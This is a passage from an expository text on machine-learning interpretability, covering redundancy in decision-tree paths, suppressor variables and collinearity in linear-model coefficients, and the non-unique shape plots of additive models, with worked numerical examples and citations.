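The case x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 follows the path "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1" to the prediction 1. But x₂ = 1 is enough by itself, because the prediction would still be 1 if x₁ changed. Suppose x₁ stands for smoke, x₂ for heat and the prediction for a fire alarm. Someone who took the path as the explanation would conclude that the alarm went off because there was heat and no smoke, even though the absence of smoke is no reason for an alarm and is only part of the path.

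The extra condition is needed because a tree sends each case down a single path, which is also what prevents conflicts. The two shortest reasons for predicting 1 are "x₁ = 1" and "x₂ = 1", and both apply when both features are 1. A decision set could contain both as rules, and the overlap would be harmless because they give the same prediction. In a tree, the second path needs the condition x₁ = 0 to keep it separate from the first.

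Whether a condition is redundant also depends on how exact the prediction needs to be. The tree that prices flats has no redundancy, because its four paths end in four different prices. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, extends the definition to numerical predictions by treating outputs within a chosen distance as the same. If a buyer doesn't care about differences of up to 100,000 euros, floor area alone explains the 60 m² flat's price of 300,000, because the only other price for flats under 80 m² is 200,000.

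### How much redundancy trees contain

A better learning algorithm cannot always remove the redundancy. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* by extending "x₁ or x₂" to m features, so that the answer is yes if at least one of them is present. If the first feature the tree tests is present, the answer is yes, and if it is absent, the same problem remains for the other m − 1 features. This repeats, so every correct tree, including the smallest, has a path on which m − 1 features are absent and the last one is present. That last feature is a sufficient reason by itself, so with 20 features, the path has 20 conditions when one would be enough.

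Izza and colleagues also prove that a tree is free of redundancy only if its paths, written as rules, never overlap and every condition in them is necessary. Very few functions can be represented this way, because the shortest reasons for a prediction tend to overlap. They therefore expect trees without redundancy to be extremely rare in practice.

Their measurements support this. They trained trees on 67 public datasets with Interpretable AI (IAI), a commercial tool designed to produce interpretable trees, and with an older program called ITI. They limited the IAI trees to six questions per path.

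| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of paths with a redundant feature | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Average share of possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Highest share of possible inputs for any dataset | 89% | 98% |

The last two rows count every combination of feature values, including ones that no real person or object may have, so they do not mean that 98% of the actual patients or borrowers in a dataset would get a redundant explanation. In the redundant paths, an average of 16% to 65% of the features were redundant, depending on the dataset. The gap between the length of a path and the size of its minimal reasons was widest in deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid disease had a length of 40, while its minimal reasons needed only five or six features.

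Published decision trees have the same flaw. Izza and colleagues checked 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and articles, and found redundant paths in every one, making up 11% to 80% of the tree's paths. They also examined optimal sparse trees, which are built by algorithms that search for the best balance between accuracy and size. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in those trees were redundant.

Siala and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 when they tested the individual conditions on each path. Some conditions were redundant because another condition on the same path implied them, as "at least 100 m²" implies "at least 80 m²". Others were redundant because the cases they excluded got the same prediction from other paths. This second kind of redundancy appeared in 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and the other 21 trees exceeded the time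 limit. On average, it affected a third of the conditions in those 175 trees. It was less common in trees from IAI, where it affected 135 of 177 trees and an average of 10% of conditions. Siala and colleagues checked each condition separately, so it may not be possible to remove all the redundant ones at once.

### Simple ideas in many pieces

One of the optimal sparse trees concerns noughts and crosses. It uses five squares of a finished board to predict whether X has won, and it is right 83% of the time. Marques-Silva works out a minimal sufficient reason for each of its eight paths:

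| Path | Prediction | Minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| X in centre | Win | X in centre |
| Not centre; top left; bottom left | Win | Top left; bottom left |
| Not centre; top left; not bottom left; top right | Win | Top left; top right |
| Not centre; top left; not bottom left; not top right | No win | Not centre; not bottom left; not top right |
| Not centre; not top left; bottom right; bottom left | Win | Bottom right; bottom left |
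| Not centre; not top left; bottom right; not bottom left; top right | Win | Bottom right; top right |
| Not centre; not top left; bottom right; not bottom left; not top right | No win | Not centre; not bottom left; not top right |
| Not centre; not top left; not bottom right | No win | The whole path |

Six of the eight paths contain something unnecessary. The right-hand column also makes it easier to see that the tree predicts a win when X has the centre, or at least one corner on each diagonal. This rule is equivalent to the whole tree. Each question in the tree is about a single square, so the rule has to be spread over several branches, and a reader could follow all eight paths correctly without noticing it.

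The problem is worse when the underlying rule compares two numbers. Suppose an auction house accepts a bid y if it is higher than the reserve price x, so the boundary between accepting and rejecting is the line y = x. A standard tree can compare x or y only with fixed thresholds, not with each other. It can approximate the line by dividing the range of reserve prices into strips and using one bid threshold in each. If both numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 million euros, 25 strips produce 50 rules, such as "if the reserve price is between 400,000 and 440,000 and the bid is above 420,000, accept". These 50 rules still give the wrong answer in 1% of cases. With k strips, the tree has 2k rules and an error rate of 1/(4k), so halving the error doubles the number of rules.

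Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, use the boundary y = x to argue that a traceable route to a decision doesn't make a model usefully explainable. They say that the tree "shatters" a simple concept into rules that are no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network. This slightly overstates the problem, since anyone can look up a particular bid in the 50 rules, and a patient reader might notice that the two thresholds rise together. But the reader gets 50 facts about auctions instead of the one that matters, which a linear model could express as y − x > 0. A tree could also express it with a single question if the analyst had included the difference between the bid and the reserve price as a feature.

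### Whether the definition survives

Defenders of trees can point out that a path with redundant conditions is still true. Marques-Silva accepts that redundancy does not make an explanation incorrect, but objects that it draws attention to irrelevant features when people can consider only a few things at a time. In an example from Izza and colleagues, unnecessary conditions distract a doctor from the symptoms that are crucial to a diagnosis. Marques-Silva also argues that if redundancy were acceptable, listing all the features would be an acceptable explanation of every prediction. This argument is weaker because redundancy is a matter of degree. A path with four conditions, one unnecessary, is far more helpful than a list of 50 features. The defence also applies only to trees, because in a rule list with alternating predictions, the printed condition may not be sufficient for the prediction.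 Making it sufficient means adding conditions from earlier rules.

A more practical reply is that a computer can remove the redundancy from a tree's paths. The noughts-and-crosses tree shows how. Take the path with five conditions that ends in a win: not centre, not top left, bottom right, not bottom left, top right. Only three paths in the tree end in "no win", and the reason must include at least one condition that rules out each of them:

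- "Not centre; not top left; not bottom right" conflicts with the chosen path only at the bottom right.
- "Not centre; not top left; bottom right; not bottom left; not top right" conflicts with it only at the top right.
- "Not centre; top left; not bottom left; not top right" conflicts with it at the top left and the top right.

Keeping the conditions on the bottom right and top right therefore blocks all three, so the other conditions can be dropped. This method's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. In the experiments by Izza and colleagues, removing the redundancy from an IAI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train it. For rule lists, however, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that finding even one minimal reason for a prediction is computationally hard in the worst case.

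Short reasons make trees more useful, but they don't help the definition much, because a separate program finds them by analysing the tree after training. They are therefore post-hoc explanations, although they come with a proof of correctness. Izza and colleagues conclude that calling trees interpretable is justified because computers can explain them efficiently, not because their paths are short. This is close to Barceló and colleagues' proposal to define interpretability by how much computation explanations take, and it doesn't refer to what people can read. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) likewise argue that trees, lists and sets must themselves be explained when people want to know why a model made a prediction, without unnecessary information.

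Trees are better suited to explaining why a model did not make a different prediction. Izza and colleagues prove that each minimal set of changes that would reverse a prediction corresponds to a path with a different outcome. A rejected applicant can therefore read the paths that end in approval to see which conditions to meet. There are never more of these minimal sets of changes than there are paths with a different outcome, whereas the number of minimal sufficient reasons can grow exponentially.

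The strongest reply is that some readers want to know the procedure rather than a minimal reason. One of the textbook trees predicts whether someone will read an online post. It first tests length and predicts that the person will skip any long post. For short posts, it predicts that the person will read new threads, and will read follow-ups only if the author is known. For a long follow-up by an unknown author, the prediction "skip" has two minimal reasons. One is that the post is long, and the other is that it is a follow-up by an unknown author, which would lead to "skip" even if the post were short. Both are logically correct, but the tree used only the length. An engineer who wants to know what the program did needs the path. Izza and colleagues partly accept this point, since they prefer reasons that use only features on the path.

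The argument against trees depends on what people want from an explanation. Izza and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their conclusion to cases where interpretability means short explanations. If understanding a model means being able to carry out its procedure, redundancy doesn't count against the definition, and a court clerk who can apply the CORELS list to any defendant understands the list. Readable rules are not enough if understanding includes knowing which facts determined a prediction or what general idea the rules express.

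A person can sometimes get the reason directly from the printed rule. Siala and colleagues prove that the features in a matching rule are a minimal sufficient reason if the set has no negative overlap and the rule has no redundant conditions, at least when each condition requires a feature to have a particular value. In their tests, standard software often produced models that fail one of these requirements. The CORELS list does not state the 22-year-old woman's reason, but she can make up for that by checking her details against three conditions. The rule sets from Orange had 175 rules on average, and she would probably need a computer to find her reason in one of them.

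## Coefficients of linear models

In a linear model, a reader has no rule order to untangle and no path to trim, because every feature enters every prediction in the same way. With features x₁ to x_d, the prediction is

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d

where b₀ is a constant and each of the other b's is the coefficient, or weight, of one feature. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, give the standard reading: a coefficient is the effect of a one-unit rise in its feature while all the other features stay the same. The 4 in the formula for flats, price = 50 + 4 × area − 10 × distance, is one such coefficient.

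### What the standard reading guarantees

If xⱼ rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the prediction changes by bⱼ, because all the other terms cancel when the old prediction is subtracted from the new one. This holds for every flat, including flats that nobody has built, wherever the data came from. A coefficient of zero means that the formula ignores the feature. In logistic regression, the coefficients add to the logarithm of the odds. If a feature has a coefficient of 0.69, raising it by 1 doubles the odds, which raises a patient's risk from 1% to 2%, or from 50% to 67%.

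Most readers want to know more than this. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual inference in physics that a feature with a large weight contributes strongly to the target, so the weights measure how important the features are. This inference makes a claim about the outcome as well as the formula, and the subtraction does not prove that claim.

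The size of a coefficient depends on the units. The weight of 4 per square metre becomes 0.37 per square foot. Analysts therefore often standardise the features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If floor areas have a standard deviation of 25 m² and distances one of 3 km, the weights become 100 and −30, and area looks more important. Salih and Wang object that readers can then no longer see the effect per unit, but anyone who knows the standard deviations can convert the weights back. A bigger problem is that the ranking then depends on the sample. In a town where the flats are all nearly the same size, with a standard deviation of 5 m², standardising the same formula would give area a weight of only 20.

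A coefficient can also describe a relationship that isn't a straight line. Salih and Wang give the example of hotel bookings in a tourist city, which rise with the temperature until midsummer and then fall. A linear model might give temperature a weight near zero even though temperature matters a great deal. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that the best straight-line approximation can also change when the inputs are distributed differently. Suppose that y is exactly x². The best slope is 1 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 if x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, even though the relationship between x and y is the same in both cases.

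Multiplying each coefficient by a flat's own values gives an exact breakdown of its predicted price, which for the 60 m² flat is 50 + 240 − 20. Salih and Wang therefore overstate their case when they claim that linear models cannot explain individual predictions because a coefficient is an average over all cases. Their objection to the phrase "while all the other features stay the same" is stronger. Real features tend to change together, so the standard reading may describe a comparison between cases that rarely occur.

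### A weight on a feature that predicts nothing

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a very simple example of how far a weight can be from what readers take it to mean. The target is Y, the second feature X₂ is independent of Y, and the first feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* applies the same idea to brain scans. The strength of one connection in the brain equals a person's cognitive score minus the amount they moved in the scanner, and the strength of another equals the movement alone. Here it is with invented numbers for four people:

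| Person | Score Y | Movement X₂ | X₁ = Y − X₂ | X₁ + X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 14 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| D | 14 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The best model is X₁ + X₂, which predicts every score perfectly and gives both features a weight of 1. By itself, X₂ is useless for predicting the score, because the two people who moved little scored 10 and 14, and so did the two who moved a lot. Yet a reader would naturally conclude from the weights that both connections are equally related to cognition.

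X₂ has a weight because it corrects X₁. A and D have the same X₁, but their scores differ by 4 points. Without X₂, a linear model can do no better than predict 12 for both. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

The standard reading is still true here. If X₂ rises by 1 and X₁ stays the same, the prediction rises by 1. But X₁ is the score minus the movement, so it can stay the same only if the score also rises by 1. If someone moves more but has the same score, X₁ falls by as much as X₂ rises, and the prediction doesn't change. Haufe and colleagues observe that the model's output is statistically independent of X₂, and question whether it makes sense to say that such a model "uses" X₂.

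Their more realistic example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model has to compare each patient's reading with what is usual at that age, so it gives age a weight. A doctor who concluded from that weight that the disease becomes rarer with age would be wrong. The same problem affects checks for discrimination. If a hiring model has a weight on sex, sex may help predict performance at work, or the model may be removing an irrelevant difference between the sexes from another feature, such as a test score. An auditor who sees only the coefficients cannot tell which.

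### The general two-feature case

In the brain-scan example, X₂ measures the noise in X₁ exactly. Haufe and colleagues also analyse a more general case, in which the noise in the two features is only correlated. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

X₁ = Y + H₁
X₂ = H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only X₁ contains any information about Y. The best linear classifier still has these weights:

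w₁ = α, w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂

The factor α only scales the two weights so that their squares add up to 1. Since X₂ consists entirely of noise, the model can use it to estimate the noise in X₁. The best estimate is (c × s₁/s₂) × X₂, and subtracting it from X₁ gives the classifier. The weight on X₂ is therefore zero only if the two noises are uncorrelated, and its sign depends on the noise, not on Y. It can also be arbitrarily large relative to w₁, because it grows as s₂ shrinks.

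*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an earlier, numerical example with two simulated measurement channels. The first averaged +1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averaged 0 in both. The noise had variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, so the uninformative second channel got twice the weight of the first (0.30/0.15 = 2). Including the second channel improved prediction, raising the correlation with the true class from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92 for the two together.

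Removing a feature to see whether accuracy falls doesn't show whether it is a suppressor either. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the results of such tests in the general case. The error rises whenever c is not zero, whether an analyst sets the weight on X₂ to zero or shuffles the values of X₂ among the cases. X₂ therefore looks important, and it is important to the model's accuracy, even though it has no association with the target.

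These examples depend on facts that are missing from the formula. The prediction X₁ + X₂ could also describe a case where X₁ and X₂ are the independent incomes of two partners and Y is their household income. Both weights are again 1, but here each feature contributes its own information about Y. Someone who has only the formula cannot distinguish this case from the brain scans. Haufe and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that "even simple models cannot be unambiguously interpreted" unless people know how the training data are distributed or how they arose. They accept that simplicity helps with some interpretations, for instance because a model with few features leaves less to investigate.

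*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that artificial examples with suppressor variables refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. The examples do show that a non-zero weight is not evidence of an association with the target. But X₁ + X₂ is still easy to follow as a formula, and artificial examples cannot show how often suppressors get large weights in practice.

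### Collinearity

Suppressors are a problem even when the weights are exactly right. Strong correlation between features, called collinearity, is another problem because the data may then contain very little information about what each weight should be.

Suppose that a model predicts the price of a flat from two measurements of its floor area, one by a surveyor and one by the seller. All three variables are standardised. The two measurements have a correlation of r = 0.99 with each other, and their correlations with price are R₁ = 0.81 for the surveyor's and R₂ = 0.79 for the seller's. Least squares, the usual fitting method, minimises the average squared error. For two features it gives

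w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂)/(1 − r²)
w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁)/(1 − r²)

The surveyor's measurement has a weight of 1.40. The seller's has a weight of −0.60, even though flats that the seller measures as larger are clearly more expensive.

The weights are so uncertain because adding some amount δ to the first and subtracting it from the second hardly worsens the fit. This changes the prediction by δ × (x₁ − x₂), which is tiny for most flats because their two measurements are nearly equal. The data determine the sum of the weights well, but only the few flats where the measurements disagree provide information about how to divide it.

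Statisticians express this as the variance of a weight, which is the average squared amount by which the weight would differ from its mean if they repeated the analysis on fresh samples:

Var(w) = (σ²/N) × 1/(1 − r²)

Here N is the number of flats and σ² is the part of the variation in price that the features cannot account for. The last factor is the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 when the features are uncorrelated and grows quickly as r approaches 1:

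| Correlation r | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 500 |

At r = 0.99, the variance is about 50 times as large as without the correlation, and the typical error is about 7 times as large. With 50 flats, each weight would have a standard error of about 0.58 instead of 0.08. The analyst could make up for this by collecting data on 50 times as many flats. With more than two features, r² becomes the share of a feature's variation that all the others can jointly predict. A feature can therefore have a large inflation factor even if it isn't strongly correlated with any one of them.

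### Superconductors and glass

The physicists Sharma and colleagues set two requirements for reading a feature's weight as its importance. The first is statistical robustness, which means the weights should stay about the same if someone fits the model to another sample collected under the same conditions. The second is physical consistency, which means features that measure similar things should have weights of the same sign and similar size, and no weight should be enormous.

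They tested these conditions mainly on two datasets. One contains 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The target is that temperature, and the 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten statistics for each of eight properties of those elements, such as the mean, geometric mean and range of their atomic masses. The other dataset comes from a computer simulation of a liquid that forms a glass. The target is how far each of 40,000 particles moves, and the 60 features are six properties of a particle's surroundings, such as density and energy, each averaged over ten distances.

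Sharma and colleagues first drew random samples 500 times, each with ten times as many cases as features, a realistic size for many studies. The models predicted well, but many weights varied from sample to sample by at least their average size, so the first condition failed. In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights. Its variance inflation factor was around 10,000, and statisticians usually treat anything above 10 as severe. The factors in the glass data were even higher.

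They then used samples with 200 times as many cases as features. The weights became much more stable, and the models explained about 74% of the variation in both datasets, on new cases as well as on the training data. But the average weights hardly changed, and they failed the second condition. The mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass are strongly correlated with each other, and their correlations with the critical temperature have the same sign, yet their weights had opposite signs. In the glass data, the weights for a single property rose and fell as the averaging distance increased.

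More data cannot cure these swings, as the two measurements of floor area show. The model there is the same as

0.40 × (x₁ + x₂) + 1.00 × (x₁ − x₂)

The sum of the measurements varies a lot, but their difference varies very little. Least squares divides each combination's association with the target by the combination's own variance, so even a weak association with the difference produces a large coefficient. Because the difference has opposite signs on the two features, this coefficient pushes their weights in opposite directions. Sharma and colleagues show that the same thing happens with many features. The combinations that vary least tend to alternate in sign between neighbouring features, and least squares magnifies them most.

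Weights that alternate in sign can be correct. If surveyors' measurements are more closely related to price than sellers' measurements are, the difference between them contains information, and the model needs a negative weight to make the best use of it. But readers can't then interpret each weight as the contribution of its own feature.

### What ridge regularisation repairs

The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds to the average error a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A number α sets the strength of the penalty and is added to the variance of every combination before the division. This has little effect on combinations that vary a lot and mainly shrinks the unstable ones, which hardly vary.

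Sharma and colleagues found that with α = 0.1 the weights varied much less between samples and the swings mostly disappeared, while the predictions remained good. They also prove that the variance inflation factor is at most 1/(4α) over the range of α that matters in practice, so an α of 0.025 is enough to limit it to at most 10. The factor followed a similar pattern in other datasets, including ones on wine quality, household energy use and online news.

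Ridge regression does not show which weights are the right ones to interpret. This is what it does to the example with the two measurements:

| α | Surveyor's weight | Seller's weight | Variation in price explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | −0.60 | 66.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 65.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 64.5% |

The seller's weight changes from clearly negative to positive, while accuracy falls by less than two percentage points. Analysts normally choose α to get the best predictions on new data, but Sharma and colleagues argue that when several sets of weights predict almost equally well, this is no reason to prefer one of them for interpretation. As α gets very large, the weights become proportional to each feature's plain correlation with the target. The weights look more sensible partly because the model makes less use of the relationships between features.

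### What a reader can still learn

A defender of linear models can reply that none of this makes the function less readable. The coefficients 1.40 and −0.60 determine every prediction exactly, and a seller who reports a larger area will get a lower price from the model. This is a good defence if the question is only about the model's output. Haufe and colleagues warn against using the coefficients to draw conclusions about the outcome itself, because changing a suppressor can change the output without affecting the outcome. So the definition works if understanding the coefficients means knowing the function. Whether an intelligible model must also convey facts about the world comes up again in "Whether reading a model amounts to understanding its reasoning".

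Another reply is that readers can convert the weights into something more informative. In the 2013 paper, Haufe and colleagues distinguish backward models, which calculate the target from the measurements, from forward models, which describe how the target shows up in the measurements. Ordinary prediction models are backward models. For a model with one output, each feature's entry in the corresponding forward model, called its pattern, is

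aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ)/Var(ŷ)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. For the four people in the scanner, the covariance with the prediction is 4 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, and the prediction has a variance of 4. The pattern is therefore 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, which correctly identifies X₂ as the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues prove that each linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model. They also show that the weights are proportional to the pattern only if the features are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of brain data.

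Which version someone needs depends on what they want to do. For a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals, the weights matter because they extract the signal most accurately. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the signal comes from. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on the weights might remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that needed removing.

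Patterns can also be more stable than weights. Chen (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, used brain scans to predict psychological measures and compared the results from two halves of the sample. With 2,600 participants, agreement between the patterns from the two halves averaged 0.75 for cognitive measures, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health, where 1 is perfect agreement. The original weights were unreliable even at that sample size.

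But people can't learn from the pattern what they hoped to learn from the coefficients. Haufe and colleagues show that for a model fitted by least squares, the pattern reduces to the covariance between each feature and the target. An analyst could calculate that without fitting a model, so in this case the pattern shows nothing about how the model combines its features. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the method to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They insist on using the model's output instead of the true target, because otherwise the result would explain the task rather than the model. Patterns don't reveal causes either. In the scanner example, X₁ has a pattern of 1, but changing the strength of that connection would not change anyone's score, because the connection only reflects the score.

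Knowledge of the subject can help more. A doctor who knows that blood pressure rises with age will expect a correction for age and won't mistake the correction for a risk factor. The analyst can also build that knowledge into the features, for example by replacing blood pressure and age with the amount by which a patient's pressure exceeds the normal level for their age. Similarly, the analyst can replace the two measurements of floor area with their average and the difference between them, which have weights of 0.80 and 1.00. The predictions stay the same, but the new features are uncorrelated. With 50 flats, the standard error is about 0.08 for the average's weight and 0.58 for the difference's, so a reader can see that the first weight is well established and the second is not.

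Reading coefficients works less well with dozens of overlapping features. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of a simulated glass, started with 276 features describing the distances and angles between neighbouring particles. Ridge regression steadied the weights, but there were still too many to give a physical picture. The physicists got models they could interpret only after reducing the number of features, and these models pointed to how tightly the particles are packed and how the mixture of particle types varies from place to place. Automatic methods for combining features can produce new features that are mixtures of many old ones and may have no obvious meaning. Salih and Wang add that medical researchers often want to keep all their features, even strongly correlated ones, because each has its own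 clinical meaning and may lead to a different recommendation.

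## Graphs of additive models

Additive models, which have a curve where a linear model has a coefficient, share this general form:

g(ŷ) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here f₀ is a constant, each of the other f's is the curve for one feature, and g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. When the model predicts a price, g leaves it unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, g converts the probability to the logarithm of the odds. The graph of one curve is called a shape plot. Much of the field relies on the idea that additive models are readable. Bassan and colleagues call this a foundational assumption and point out that many post-hoc methods explain a black box by approximating it with an additive model.

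### Drawing and reading the curves

To get a prediction, a reader finds the patient's value on each graph, reads off the height of the curve and adds the heights to the constant. Suppose a model of the risk of death has a constant of −2.2, and a patient's heights are +0.9 for age, +0.5 for blood pressure and −0.3 for asthma. The total is −1.1, which means odds of about 0.33 and a risk of 25%. With the constant alone, the risk would be 10%. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) give this simple procedure as a reason to call generalised additive models (GAMs) interpretable.

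The zero line on each graph is a convention. If an analyst raised the whole age curve by 1 and lowered the whole blood pressure curve by 1, every prediction would stay the same. Software usually shifts each curve to average zero over the data, which makes the constant equal to the average prediction on the model's scale. A height of −0.3 then means "lower than average", but only differences in height within a graph are independent of where zero is placed.

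Several algorithms can fit the curves, and each tends to produce curves of a particular shape:

| Method | How it builds a curve | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Splines | Joins simple polynomials and penalises roughness | Smooth curves |
| Boosted trees | Adds up many tiny trees, each using one feature | Steps and sudden jumps |
| Fused lasso | Gives each value of a feature its own height and penalises differences between neighbours | Flat stretches with a few jumps |
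| Neural networks | Trains one small network per feature | Depends on the network |

To predict the prices of flats, boosting starts with the average price for every flat. The algorithm fits a tiny tree to the errors using only floor area, adds the tree's output to the area curve and recalculates the errors. It then does the same with distance, and alternates between the two features until predictions on separate data stop improving. Because each tree uses only one feature, the trees for area add up to a single curve that a person can look at.

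### Heatmaps for pairs of features

A model with one curve per feature cannot represent an interaction between features. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals in a city. On working days, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they have one broad peak around midday. A plain additive model has only one curve for the hour of day, so it averages the two patterns and fits neither.

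The usual solution is to add terms for selected pairs of features:

g(ŷ) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pairwise term is shown as a heatmap, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. The reader finds the cell that matches the two feature values and adds its contribution to the values from the other graphs. One common algorithm ranks the possible pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and includes the highest-ranked ones in the model.

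These models are more accurate but harder to read. A heatmap's contribution belongs to two features jointly, so the prediction no longer divides into one amount per feature. The effect of a single feature is also spread over several graphs. In the bicycle model that *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) examines, a reader has to combine one curve with seven heatmaps to see how the hour affects rentals.

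### The asthma graph

The best-known shape plot in this literature has two heights, one for pneumonia patients with asthma and one for those without. Asthma appears to lower the risk of death, the same pattern that a rule learner had found in the 1990s. That earlier work was part of a University of Pittsburgh Medical Center project that aimed to cut the cost of care, according to *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*. About one in ten pneumonia patients died.

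The team may have lost little accuracy by choosing logistic regression over neural networks. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* compared these two methods with rule learning and several others, and their error rates were all within 1% of each other. When the models predicted survival for about 30% of the patients, all had error rates below 1.5%. They differed more in how many variables and parameters they used.

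Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with pairwise terms, and its graphs revealed more than the old rules had. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s neural network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. The rule learner had produced no rules about either, so nobody noticed until they saw the additive model's graph of each feature.

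The graph for asthma did not show why the risk was lower. The algorithm would fit the same two heights if asthma protected the lungs, if asthmatics caught milder forms of pneumonia or if hospitals treated them better, because patients with asthma would die less often in each case. A model meant to guide the decision to admit a patient cannot use treatment as a feature, because treatment comes after that decision. The explanation, that these patients received intensive care, came from knowledge of how hospitals work. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

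The problem was easier to find than to correct. An analyst can edit an additive model by setting both heights in the asthma graph to zero, which gives an asthmatic the same predicted risk as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. But that risk is probably still too low for an asthmatic whom the hospital sends home. The correct height depends on how often asthmatics die without special care, and the hospital's records contain little information about this. Caruana notes in his slides that collecting the right data would be unethical.

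Whether the graph is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care that patients normally receive, and under that care, asthma is associated with a lower risk. The graph is the same for both uses, so someone who fully understands it still needs to know how the hospital produced the data and what the prediction is for.

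### One function with different graphs

Heatmaps create another difficulty, which concerns the function itself. Suppose that a flat is worth an extra 40,000 euros if it has a lift and is on an upper floor, and nothing extra otherwise. Here are three ways to draw this premium, in thousands of euros:

| | Constant | Lift graph (no, yes) | Upper-floor graph (no, yes) | Heatmap (neither, only one, both) |
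|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, +40 |
| Version B | 0 | 0, +40 | 0, +40 | 0, −40, −40 |
| Version C | +10 | −10, +10 | −10, +10 | +10, −10, +10 |

All three versions give the same premium for every flat. For a flat with both features, version B gives 40 + 40 − 40 = 40, and version C gives 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40. But the lift graph is a horizontal line in version A, rises by 40 in version B and rises by 20 in version C. Someone who looks only at that graph could conclude that a lift adds nothing, 40,000 euros or 20,000 euros, depending on the version.

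The algebra is simple. If x₁ is 1 for a flat with a lift, x₂ is 1 for a flat on an upper floor and both are 0 otherwise, the premium is 40 times x₁x₂, and

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼

The left side has only an interaction, so both single-feature graphs are flat, as in version A. The right side also has a rising line for each feature, as in version C. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses yes-or-no features in this way to show that "and" and "or" differ only in their single-feature effects, although they look like different kinds of interaction. The same problem arises with continuous features. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, so an analyst can make both single-feature effects disappear without changing the function.

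Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the prediction. If price equals floor area times the price per square metre, the two features interact in their effect on price, but not in their effect on the logarithm of price, which is the sum of their logarithms. A medical model whose curves add up in log odds can therefore have interactions when a doctor reads its predictions as percentages.

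In the definition's defense, each complete set of graphs still determines every prediction, and a person who adds up the heights correctly will always get the model's prediction. But people value additive models because they can look at one graph and learn the contribution of one feature, which is how Lou and colleagues defined intelligibility. When a model includes heatmaps, a reader can understand a graph completely and still draw a conclusion about the feature that another set of graphs for the same function would contradict. Models without pairwise terms avoid this problem once each curve averages zero, unless some features are so closely related that one curve can substitute for others.

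### Purification

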